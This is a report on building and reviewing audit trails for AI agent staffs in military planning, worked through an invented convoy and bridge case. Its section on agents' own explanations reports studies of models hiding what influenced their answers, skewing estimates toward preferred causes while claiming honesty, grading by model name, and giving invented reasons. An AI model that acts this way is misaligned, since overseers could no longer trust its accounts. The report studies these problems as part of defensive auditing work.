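*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It adds separate nodes for each tool call, model call, prompt and response. A reviewer can then trace the road report back to the exact text that the intelligence agent received and returned.

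Their example comes from metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent chooses the settings for each layer. Its earlier choices feed into later ones, so one error can spread through the whole part. The researchers show how to trace a decision back to its first input, and how to follow bad data forward to everything it affected. The forward search could be more urgent at the port. If someone discovers how old the image is while the buses are on the road, the search would find every other product that relied on the image, such as an ambulance schedule. The demonstration used a workflow that imitates the printing process. The live data link was still unfinished, and no investigator tried to use the method to solve a real failure.

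Bindschaedler and colleagues found some evidence that structured records help. They planted failures in simulated runs and looked for the safety checks involved. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just that one. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared their system with a very plain log, so a good commercial logging tool would probably have narrowed the gap.

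A provenance graph can also mislead. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that a system can consistently treat one thing as two even though every record is correct. Suppose the operations agent had opened a copy of the bridge picture saved as file 5020. The two votes would then trace back to different files and look independent. Comparing the files' contents would expose an exact copy, but not a cropped one. PROV lets people mark the two files as alternates of each other, but someone has to notice the resemblance first.

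The links are also only as reliable as whoever writes them. PROV holds people's accounts of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV, according to the documentation of prov, a software library for the standard. If the operations agent lists its own sources, it may leave out the image. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) avoids this by placing the recorder in a software layer that carries the traffic between agents, tools and people. That layer would log the request for file 4471 whatever the agent later wrote about it.

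### How a hash chain exposes a change

After a failed operation, somebody may want the record to look better. The usual protection starts with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

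*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and *h*ₙ is the hash of entry *n*. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, whereas a common type of real hash has 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intelligence agent opens file 4471 | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Intelligence agent reports the bridge open | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Operations agent opens file 4471 | 7c20 | e95b |

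If someone edits entry 1 to name a newer picture, its hash changes to, say, 18d4, but entry 2 still contains a3f1. The mismatch shows where the alteration begins. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate every later hash. Anyone who controls the whole log can do that quickly and produce a consistent chain.

For this reason, a copy of the latest hash has to be somewhere the people who run the log can't reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that only an outside copy can reveal a complete rewrite of the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that others still have to trust an organisation that runs its own tamper-evident log. At the port, the software could send the latest hash to higher headquarters every few minutes.

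Bindschaedler and colleagues tested what each layer of protection detects by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed tampering with the final entry, which might be the commander's approval, because no later entry contained its hash. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 fixed this. The chain also never detected a *fork*, in which someone keeps two versions of the history and shows them to different people. Only hashes stored outside the system detected forks.

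A *digital signature* links an entry to its writer. The writer's software signs the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But the check can't show who used the secret key. Intruders who take over the computer and its key can sign whatever they like from then on. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the standard answer to the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey, whose design protects entries written before the break-in. Later entries can't be trusted, even if their signatures are valid.

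### One entry among a million

To check one entry in a chain, a reviewer has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the next trusted hash. This is slow in a large log and requires access to all the entries in between, some of which may be secret. A *Merkle tree* avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs.

In a log of four entries (a, b, c and d), the software hashes each entry. It combines the hashes of a and b into a new hash, does the same for c and d, and then combines these two into a single hash, the *root*. To prove that c is in the log, the headquarters gives the reviewer c, the hash of d and the combined hash of a and b. The reviewer calculates the root from these, without reading a, b or d, and compares it with the copy at higher headquarters. If the two match, c is genuine.

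Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million needs about twenty hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only three kilobytes of proof.

The same structure can show that a log has only grown. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) distinguishes an *inclusion proof*, which shows that an entry is in the tree, from a *consistency proof*, which shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged. If higher headquarters holds the roots from 07:00 and 10:00, it can use a consistency proof to check that nobody went back after the convoy stopped and changed entries logged by 07:00.

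Merkle trees are a mature technology. Certificate Transparency, a public system for checking the certificates that identify websites, depends on them. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the current standard, a log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. If the log can't later prove that it contains the certificate, that failure is evidence that the log isn't working properly. A headquarters could do the same for warnings. An allied liaison officer who reports that the bridge looks weak would get a signed receipt and could later demand proof that the warning is in the record.

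### What a sealed record can't prove

These methods prove that nobody changed an entry after the software sealed it, but not that the entry was true. If the intelligence agent wrongly records that file 4471 is from this morning, the hash chain will preserve that error.

Hashes and signatures also can't show that the record is complete, because they cover only the entries that exist. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. Suppose that on one morning the agents send two approved orders. On another, they send the same two and a third that nobody approved, and their software leaves the third out of the log. The two logs are identical, so nobody can tell the mornings apart by examining the log alone.

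In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. As expected from the argument above, a hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Twenty-eight cases from one preprint can't show how well outside logs work in general.

The remedy is a second record, kept by a system the agents don't control. At the port, the messaging system that carries orders to the drivers could keep its own list, which should contain the same orders as the agents' log. Any difference needs an explanation, although the explanation may be innocent. In the invented email case, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the signed log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, or a person may have used the same account.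 Agents and officers should therefore never share accounts.

A missing record doesn't prove misconduct either. When the firm in the case moved its data, it lost the authorisation server's log for the hour of another email. Zhao would call the approval of that email "undecidable" rather than absent, and report the lost log as a separate failure. This distinction matters for an officer whose approval may have been in the lost log.

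Some disputes come from claims that nobody could check. For a claim such as "An officer approved every order," Zhao would first require the headquarters to state which version of the rules applied, which orders and dates it means, which records would settle the question, who writes them, and what result would count as a failure. A single order in the messaging log with no match in a complete list of approvals would then disprove the claim. Supporting it takes much more work, because the reviewer has to match every order. The method is untested, and the proofs assume that the independent writer is always accurate, which a real messaging system may not be.

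Even a good recorder can't log an action that never reaches it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of theirs. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the correct recording software was running. The recorder would still miss spoken orders, such as a major telling a driver to take the bridge.

### Volume, secrets and broken radio links

The entries take little space. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, each took 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log, so 10,000 entries from a busy morning would fill about five megabytes. The documents that agents read take more. If five agents each reread a planning packet of 243,000 characters 40 times, saving every prompt in full would take about 49 megabytes. Saving the packet once and referring to it by its hash would take a quarter of a megabyte. Pictures and video need more room, but the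 headquarters has to store most of them anyway.

Reading the record is harder than storing it. Ojewale and colleagues expect large systems to produce millions of records, which people can use only with tools that filter them and flag anomalies. If the filter is another language model, it may omit information from its summary, as planning agents do from a brief, so reviewers need access to the original entries.

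Secrecy is a harder problem for a military staff than for a bank. Including one classified satellite picture in a record can bar most of its potential reviewers from reading any of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues separate a small record of each event, with its time and hash, from the encrypted contents, and give each event its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the contents of the others. But the event keys all derive from a few other keys, and anyone who obtains the key for a batch can decrypt everything in it.

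An ally may not want to leave its data at the port. For such cases, Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers. The ally keeps its picture, and the port's trail records the picture's location, its hash and a few harmless details. A reviewer can later ask for the picture and use the hash to confirm that it is the same one. If the ally has deleted the picture or refuses to share it, the hash shows only that some file existed. The two forces should therefore agree in advance how long each will keep its files.

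A headquarters can delete sensitive material without losing the rest of the audit trail. *aiAuthZ* makes old contents unreadable but keeps the entries and their hashes, so a reviewer can still confirm that a decision took place and what its result was. A headquarters should do this only after any legal duty to keep the contents has ended.

A complete trail would show an enemy what the commander knew and doubted, which sources the agents trust, and what the staff does when nobody answers in time. An enemy who learned that the agents accept undated pictures of bridges, for example, could plant such pictures. The headquarters should therefore store the encryption keys away from the log and give few people access. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording each export of evidence as a separate event, which would also help to detect a spy.

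An outside copy needs to hold only a 32-byte root, which reveals nothing about the audit trail's contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, and estimate that this would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a cheap public network. They consider it worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to hold the evidence. A military headquarters already has a higher headquarters that can hold it. It also has a reason to avoid public ledgers, because a system that publishes a root after every 100 events reveals when the staff is busy. Sending roots to the higher headquarters on a fixed schedule avoids this.

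Units that lose contact need a simpler arrangement. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that blockchain logging needs several networked machines, which makes it impractical for a single device in the field. A convoy commander's tablet can still keep its own hash chain and send the latest hash when the radio works again. Until then, anyone who takes over the tablet can rewrite anything recorded since the last contact. The convoy's tablets could reduce this risk by exchanging hashes whenever two vehicles are close enough, because a forger would then have to change records on several tablets.

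The headquarters also shouldn't use clock times to merge the two logs into one timeline. If the tablet runs four minutes slow, a halt order sent at 09:05 might seem to have arrived before it was sent. Matching each message's sent and received entries gives a more reliable order of events.

### Does recording slow the decision?

These protections take the software very little time, which matters to commanders who are short of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 millionths of a second to record an event with full protection, compared with 20 millionths for a plain log. One event in a hundred, the one that closes a batch, took about 30 thousandths of a second. Recording 10,000 events over a morning would therefore take roughly three and a half seconds in total, and most of that work can happen in the background. The figures come from simulated work on one ordinary computer,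 but even a headquarters system ten times slower would hardly delay the agents.

Officers record information more slowly than software does, and the objection that record-keeping takes too long would be right if they had to fill in a form for every bus. The software should therefore record everything it can automatically, such as the time, what the screen showed and the version of the plan. Officers should have to add only what it can't capture, which is mostly their reason for the decision and any advice they received in person or by telephone.

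A more serious version of the objection is that officers who expect an inquiry will stop putting doubts in writing. A chief planner who distrusts the bridge picture might tell the commander only in person, so the doubt would be missing from the record and the staff would look confident. Better software can't prevent that. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not become an excuse for watching workers, and if a headquarters used its trail to count how often each captain hesitates, captains would soon hide their hesitation. Allowing access to the trail only for reviewing decisions and testing the protocol would give officers less to fear.

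The headquarters also has to decide what happens if the recorder fails at 07:05. Stopping is safer for an agent that can reserve buses or send orders by itself, because nobody could later establish what it did. The commander should not have to wait, so an officer can write the decision, the time and the reasons on paper and later enter them in the trail as a late record, with the gap marked.

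## Can a record show why the agents recommended what they did?

If a convoy stops short of a bridge, an investigator will want to know what happened, which step caused the mistake, and why the agents answered as they did. A complete log answers only the first of these questions. It can show that two agents opened the picture in file 4471 and that the commander approved route B at 07:10, but not whether the staff would have chosen the coast road without the picture.

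Case recommends recording facts separately from interpretations, so that people who disagree about the cause can still refer to the same events. At the port, the log would record the opening of file 4471 as an event. The investigator's conclusion that the file caused the failure would go in a separate entry under the investigator's name.

The record can show exactly how the voting method affected the recommendation. It holds the agents' rankings and points, so anyone can recount them and confirm that ranked voting would have produced route A instead of route B. It is much harder to explain why the agents' language models ranked the routes as they did.

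### Finding the step that went wrong

*Failure attribution* is the search for the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Researchers usually look for the decisive step, which is the earliest one that would have made the run succeed if it alone had been corrected.

The standard benchmark, Who&When, dates from 2025 and contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best accuracy in the original tests was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step.

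Results have improved a lot since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the same failures in several formats. The table shows the model's accuracy on 125 failures of automatically generated systems.

| What the model read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The raw log | 67.2% | 46.4% |
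| The log, grouped by agent | 63.2% | 48.8% |
| A graph of how agents reused one another's work | 70.4% | 52.0% |
| A graph that the model built and explored itself | 71.2% | 55.2% |

Using the best graph instead of the raw log produced 11 more correct answers out of 125. Older models gained more from a better format. Grouping the log by agent, without adding any information, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6 to 48.4 percent. On the 58 failures of hand-built systems, which are closer to what a headquarters would use, the best method found the right step only 29.3 percent of the time.

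A near miss can still help an investigator. On the generated systems, the model's answer was within three steps of the correct one in 84 percent of cases. When the answer is that close, an investigator can find the right step by reading seven log entries instead of several hundred, but a larger miss could send them to the wrong part of the log.

Attribution also depends on what the log contains. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this makes at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete records, and a model searching those records named the right agent 66 percent of the time and the right step 30 percent of the time. Without the agents' inputs, the figures fell to 56 and 19 percent. The model was also given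 the correct answer to each task, which an investigator often doesn't have. Without that answer, it found the right step in 26 percent of cases.

Many failures have several causes. At the port, the intelligence agent accepted an undated picture and left the doubt out of its message, the challenger did not object, and the chief planner accepted the assumption. Correcting any one of these errors might have kept the buses off the inland road. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that earlier findings of poor performance are due in large part to benchmarks that accept only one answer.

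Chen and colleagues deal with this by adding a rule about responsibility. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they mark that agent's step as decisive. Under this rule, the answer in the port example depends on whether anyone had told the challenger to check dates. A tool that applies the rule assigns responsibility as well as finding a cause, so an inquiry should not treat its output as a purely technical finding.

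### Why reading the log is not enough

A finished log can show that two things occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from a collection of attacks on AI agents. Online services delivered 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6 percent of the test tasks, so the first figure mostly reflected how the designers had built the collection. Similarly, if 85 percent of a staff's bad recommendations relied on aerial pictures, and 85 percent of its good ones did too, those figures would give an inquiry no reason to blame the pictures.

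Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who blames part of an agent's history to go back to that point, change only that part, and let the agent continue. Some benchmarks now use experiments of this kind. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its makers produced by replaying a successful run up to some point and inserting one error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known. The benchmark is limited because every failure in it has one inserted cause, while a real staff's failures may build up from several small ones.

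*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it repairs the failure. A model reads a failed run in a simulated retailer's back office, picks a step and proposes a different action. The software restores the situation before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the original action, because some runs succeed on a second attempt anyway. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one.

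Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51 percentage points across 62 failures, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. A repair can also succeed without identifying the original cause. For example, sending someone to look at the bridge at 07:00 would have saved the port's plan, but the mistake had entered the plan an hour earlier.

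Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs in progress, with one chance to step in before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst at preventing them, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. A headquarters that picks a challenger for its skill at explaining past failures may therefore get a poor one.

### What an agent's own explanation is worth

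An investigator could read the operations agent's reasoning or ask the agent why it preferred the bridge. Researchers test how far such accounts can be trusted by introducing something that changes a model's answer and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, by adding hints, such as a suggested answer, to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still omit what influenced the answer.

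Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A keyword count suggested that the models acknowledged the hints about 87 percent of the time in their private reasoning and about 29 percent in their final answers. A staff that stores only the final answers may be discarding the text more likely to mention such influences.

These hint tests reveal less about the newest models, which often ignore the hints. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) instead looked for influence from a model's own preferences. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's usual answer, so an unbiased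 model's estimates would fall on each side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored the good cause about 90 percent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so about 58 percent of the time.

Gemini's reasoning often mentioned the influence. Claude models often adjusted their figures until the total fell on the favorable side, while repeatedly calling the estimate honest. The problem was worse in Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, which almost never mentioned the influence, than in the summaries customers see. A headquarters that can store only summaries may therefore have a more candid record than the full reasoning would provide.

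In another of their experiments, which is closer to staff work, coding agents graded texts that one model had written but that were labeled with different models' names. All the agents gave higher grades to texts labeled with the names of more capable models, and mostly did not disclose this. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex. If the port's challenger can see which model wrote a plan, it may judge the plan by the model's name. The software can easily hide the name.

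How information reaches an agent also affects what its reasoning discloses. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or through a tool. When an answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning recorded the decision to do so less often if the evidence came through a tool than if it was in the message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for an OLMo model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

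This result is discouraging because staff agents receive most of their information through tools, although the result concerns preferences rather than facts about bridges. In the port example, the equivalent would be an email in which the commander complains about waiting. An agent that finds the email might favour the fastest route without recording why.

Questioning the agent afterwards may be even less reliable. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the private reasoning of three open models, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The models usually complied, but when asked why Einstein was missing, they mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover more fields. They disclosed the inserted reason in 1 to 18 percent of cases when it was a hatred of humans, and in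 14 to 71 percent when it was more respectable. Only an attacker would plant such sentences in a staff agent, but the experiment shows that a model can give a plausible account that has nothing to do with the text that changed its answer.

All these tests are somewhat artificial because they use planted material. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions too, though less of it in models trained to reason before answering. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. For example, anyone who read Claude's calculations about giraffes would notice how often the bet came up. An investigator can treat an agent's reasoning as a source of leads and check each one against the log or by experiment.

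### Running the decision again without the picture

Replay is the most direct experiment. Suppose the investigator gives the port's agents the same morning's inputs 100 times and counts how often they recommend route B, then makes one change and runs them another 100 times. The results below are invented.

| Change | Runs that recommend route B |
|---|---|
| None | 84 of 100 |
| Remove file 4471 for all agents, before mission analysis | 31 of 100 |
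| Remove it only from the operations agent's sources | 79 of 100 |
| Remove an unrelated picture of the port instead | 82 of 100 |
| Keep file 4471 but add its date, fourteen months ago | 38 of 100 |

Removing the picture lowers the share for route B by 53 percentage points, plus or minus about 12 points from chance variation. Removing an unrelated picture changes almost nothing, so the drop does not come just from having one fewer file.

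Removing the picture from only the operations agent's input also has little effect, because that agent still reads a road report that describes the bridge as open. An investigator who tried only this would wrongly conclude that the picture hardly mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp likewise distinguish between editing what an agent sees at one step, which measures the effect at that step, and restarting from before an event happened, which is necessary to measure the event's whole effect.

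The last row may matter most to an inquiry. The agents would usually have avoided the bridge if they had known how old the picture was, so the missing date was a major cause of the mistake. This suggests that the fault lies more with the database, or with whoever entered the file, than with the agents' judgement.

The results still can't prove that the picture decided the recommendation on the actual morning. With the picture, 84 runs in 100 recommend route B. Without it, 31 do, so at least 53 of the 84 must have depended on the picture. At most 69 did, because only 69 runs in 100 recommend something else when the picture is missing. The chance that the picture was decisive that morning is therefore between 63 percent (53/84) and 82 percent (69/84), before allowing for chance variation. Betley and colleagues can likewise measure how often a bias changes a model's answers, but can't tell whether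 it changed a particular one.

Small effects take many more runs to detect. If removing a source lowered the share from 84 to 78 percent, 100 runs of each version would be too few to distinguish the change from chance. Measuring the change to within five percentage points would take about 470 runs of each.

Replay can also miss a cause that has a backup. If the database holds a copy of the bridge picture, file 4471, under another name, removing only one of them may change nothing, so the investigator has to remove both. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a program for such experiments, accounts for combinations by using the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's effect over the different combinations of other steps. So far its tests have used only artificial examples with known causes.

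A headquarters could test how much a recommendation depends on each major source before the commander decides, instead of waiting for an inquiry after a failure. If a planning run takes a few minutes and the computers can handle many at once, the software could repeat the planning with each source removed in turn. Twenty runs of each version would be enough to reveal an effect as large as the picture's. The commander would then learn at 07:00, while the decision is still open, that the case for route B mostly disappears without one undated picture.

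### When the replay does not match the original

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same inputs can produce different recommendations. Engineers can sometimes make a run repeatable by saving the state of the random number generator, but this is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved situations in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files had matching hashes but left out the generator's state. When the researchers saved it too, every copy matched the original.

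A headquarters that only compared its replays with one another would have missed the problem. It should compare unchanged replays with the original run before drawing conclusions from a changed replay. In this experiment the differences never affected the final result, and no language model took part, so nobody knows how much such errors matter for a staff.

Exact repetition may be impossible when a company runs the model on its own computers. Bakish and colleagues could not set the sampling controls for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 on Amazon's service. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept a statistical match in such cases. The unchanged replays would have to recommend route B about as often as the original system did, within a margin the investigator sets beforehand. But a headquarters usually has only one original run, which is weak evidence of how often the system would have chosen that route. It could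 solve this by running the agents 20 times on the morning itself and keeping all the results.

A company may also withdraw the model before the inquiry starts. Replaying the decision on its successor would show only what the successor does with the same picture. The military can keep a copy of an open model indefinitely. For a hosted model, it could require by contract that the company preserve each version for a fixed period, or run the most important replays within days.

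Replay is also harder when the data has changed. Canale and Soulis can repeat every recorded action in their simulated office and check that each response is identical. A live map service, however, won't return this morning's results next month, so the investigator has to use the saved responses, which don't cover anything new an agent does. Without file 4471, the intelligence agent might search for another picture, and the record would have no response to that search. The investigator can return "no result" or supply whatever the database held that morning, but has to report which, because the choice could decide the outcome.

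Replayed agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Replay covers only the agents, because the commander now knows the bridge was impassable and can't consider the 07:10 situation again without that knowledge.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's answers from the numbers it computes while producing them. This could help when the written reasoning leaves something out. For example, it could show whether the intelligence agent had detected that the picture was undated before it reported the bridge open.

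Some of these tools now produce readable text. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into words. It also describes a kind of mental workspace in the model that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. Hao and colleagues found that internal patterns associated with deception and flattery were strongly active while their models gave false reasons for leaving out Einstein.

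A headquarters should not treat such findings as proof unless someone has tested how often the tools are right. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team has turned to tasks where researchers can run such tests.

A translation of an agent's internal activity is a model's output and can be wrong. Even a correct translation might show only that the agent had detected the missing date, not that this affected its answer. The investigator could still use the translation to choose what to change in the next replay. For instance, if it suggests that the agent was treating the deadline as a problem, the investigator can replay the morning with a later deadline.

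These methods need the numbers the model computes internally, which the supplier of a hosted model normally doesn't share. Military researchers could recompute them from the saved inputs if the model were open, but an inquiry into a hosted model would depend on the company whose product it is investigating.

### Does a recommendation need an explanation?

Some people think commanders should not act on a language model's recommendations because nobody can yet reliably explain why a model answered as it did. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more generally that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to understand directly, because an explanation added to an opaque model can misrepresent it. The experiments on stated reasoning support that concern. Applied strictly, Rudin's principle would prevent staffs from using language models to choose a route, but would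 still allow them to use the models to count buses.

One counterargument is that people can't reliably explain their own decisions either. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for a reason, none of them mentioned its position. A staff officer who explains a plan to an inquiry may also be constructing a reason afterwards, without meaning to deceive. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the philosopher Alex John London, writing about medicine in 2019, argued that tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

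Aspirin, however, had a long record with many patients. An agent that has counted buses correctly a thousand times has a similar record, so an officer can reasonably rely on its counts without knowing how it makes them. No staff will have a record like that for evacuating this port. Test results are a weaker substitute for reasons when the decision is less like the cases tested.

The comparison with people also leaves out scale. Officers have different hidden biases, and colleagues may notice them over the years. If every headquarters uses the same model, the same bias can affect all of their plans at once. But the model's bias would be easier to measure than an officer's, because testers can run the model 200 times with one detail changed.

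Part of the disagreement comes from using "explanation" for both the cause of the agent's answer and the case for the plan. A commander can check the case for route B without knowing how the model reached its answer. If the bridge authority's load table lists a limit above the weight of a loaded bus, and a driver has just crossed, the bridge is a sound choice even if the agent proposed it for a bad reason. If the only support is an undated picture, even a perfect account of the agent's reasoning would not show that the bridge is safe.

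Checking the case for a plan is less effective at catching skewed estimates and omissions. An agent with a hidden preference for speed could put the risk to the sick slightly too low, and every figure in its brief would still look reasonable. The giraffe experiment suggests a way to look for this before the staff relies on the agents. The test team can change a detail that should not matter, such as the nationality of the civilians or the company that owns the buses, and run the plan many times. If the estimated risk changes with the detail, the headquarters has found an influence that may not appear in the agents' written reasons.

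## Who requires such records, and who reviews them?

An investigator can replay the port decision only if somebody kept that morning's inputs, and few of the current rules on military AI would have required the headquarters to keep them. Most require documentation of the system, such as how its makers designed and tested it. That documentation could be complete without recording what the agents advised on the day of the evacuation.

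### Rules in force

| Rule | What it asks for | Does it require a record of a particular decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ethical principles (2020) | AI must be "traceable": people understand how it works and can audit its methods, data sources and design | No, only documentation of the system |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Weapons with autonomy use technology and data "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by" the people concerned | No, only a system that people can audit |
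| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Fast adoption, because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" | No |
| British defence AI principles (2022) | Ways to understand a system must be "an explicit part of system design" | No, only features of the system |
| NATO principles (2021) | AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | No, only ways to review the system |
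| US Federal Records Act | Agencies keep "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions, among other things | Yes, in general terms |
| First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | Attackers "do everything feasible to verify" their targets, and all operations take "constant care" to spare civilians | No, although an investigator would need one |

The "traceable" principle covers every AI system the Pentagon uses, including agents that plan evacuations. It would help an investigator learn how engineers built the intelligence agent. But a headquarters could comply with it without saving file 4471 or the agents' votes.

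Directive 3000.09 is more detailed, but it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not apply to the port's agents. It may apply to software that proposes targets, because it lists pointing out and ranking targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, but somebody still has to decide whether a planning tool in a headquarters is part of a weapon.

The January 2026 strategy made Agent Network one of its leading projects but added no rule about recording what agents advise. The British and NATO principles cover advice, and both call for clear human responsibility. A force can hardly show who was responsible without some record of who decided, but neither text specifies what that record must contain. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

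Of the American rules discussed here, only the Federal Records Act clearly covers individual decisions, and it applies whether or not a staff used AI. But it was written for paper files, and a records officer could reasonably conclude that the signed order and the briefing slides are "adequate", even though neither would show that two agents relied on the same picture.

The law of armed conflict also applies at the port. Besides constant care, the protocol requires armed forces to do what they can to move civilians away from military objectives, as the evacuation does. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. States must also investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. None of these duties specifies which records to keep.

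A record can also protect the commander. Under the usual legal test, reviewers judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what emerged later. If the screen at 07:10 showed "bridge open" without a date, a saved image of it is strong evidence in the commander's defence.

### Two Senate bills

Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) has the most specific requirement. It applies to weapon systems that use AI to propose or engage targets, or to propose courses of action, in support of decisions to use force. Each system would have to keep records of particular decisions, covering "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", including the actions of the accountable commander. The records would have to be "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance".

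"Decision logic" is the weak part of that list. Software can store the logic of a fixed rule but not how a language model actually reached a decision, so a supplier might save the explanation the model generated and claim to have met the requirement. The bill would be stronger if it named the inputs, the model version and the messages between agents as records to keep.

Another clause would require systems to give operators timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data they rely on. This feedback would matter more before a decision than after it. For example, the screen could show a warning when a picture's date is unknown.

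The bill's record-keeping rule would exempt systems that are not weapons, unarmed platforms, and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. The port's agents would be exempt, and a company could argue that its targeting software is too. Before most autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials would have to confirm that the weapons provide "secure logging to enable traceability", but semi-autonomous weapons would not need that review.

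The exceptions do not apply to the bill's reporting section. Twice a year, the defence secretary would send Congress after-action reports on significant operational uses of any AI in the department, including how well human oversight worked. These reports could cover an evacuation planned by agents. The department would decide which uses count as significant. It might also have little to report if it had no duty to keep detailed records.

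Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* bases its requirements on the consequences of a use instead of the type of machine. Before the department could deploy a "high-consequence" application, an official at the level of under secretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it met several conditions, including logging, auditability and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". The bill leaves the contents of the log to the department.

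The bill would cover software that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations, whether or not anyone regards the software as a weapon. It is less certain to cover the port. Its definition of high-consequence AI mentions decision support in time-sensitive operations and mission-critical logistics, but neither is on the list of categories that the secretary must designate. The secretary could add them if a malfunction risked deaths or a major mission failure, and putting buses on a weak bridge would seem to meet that test.

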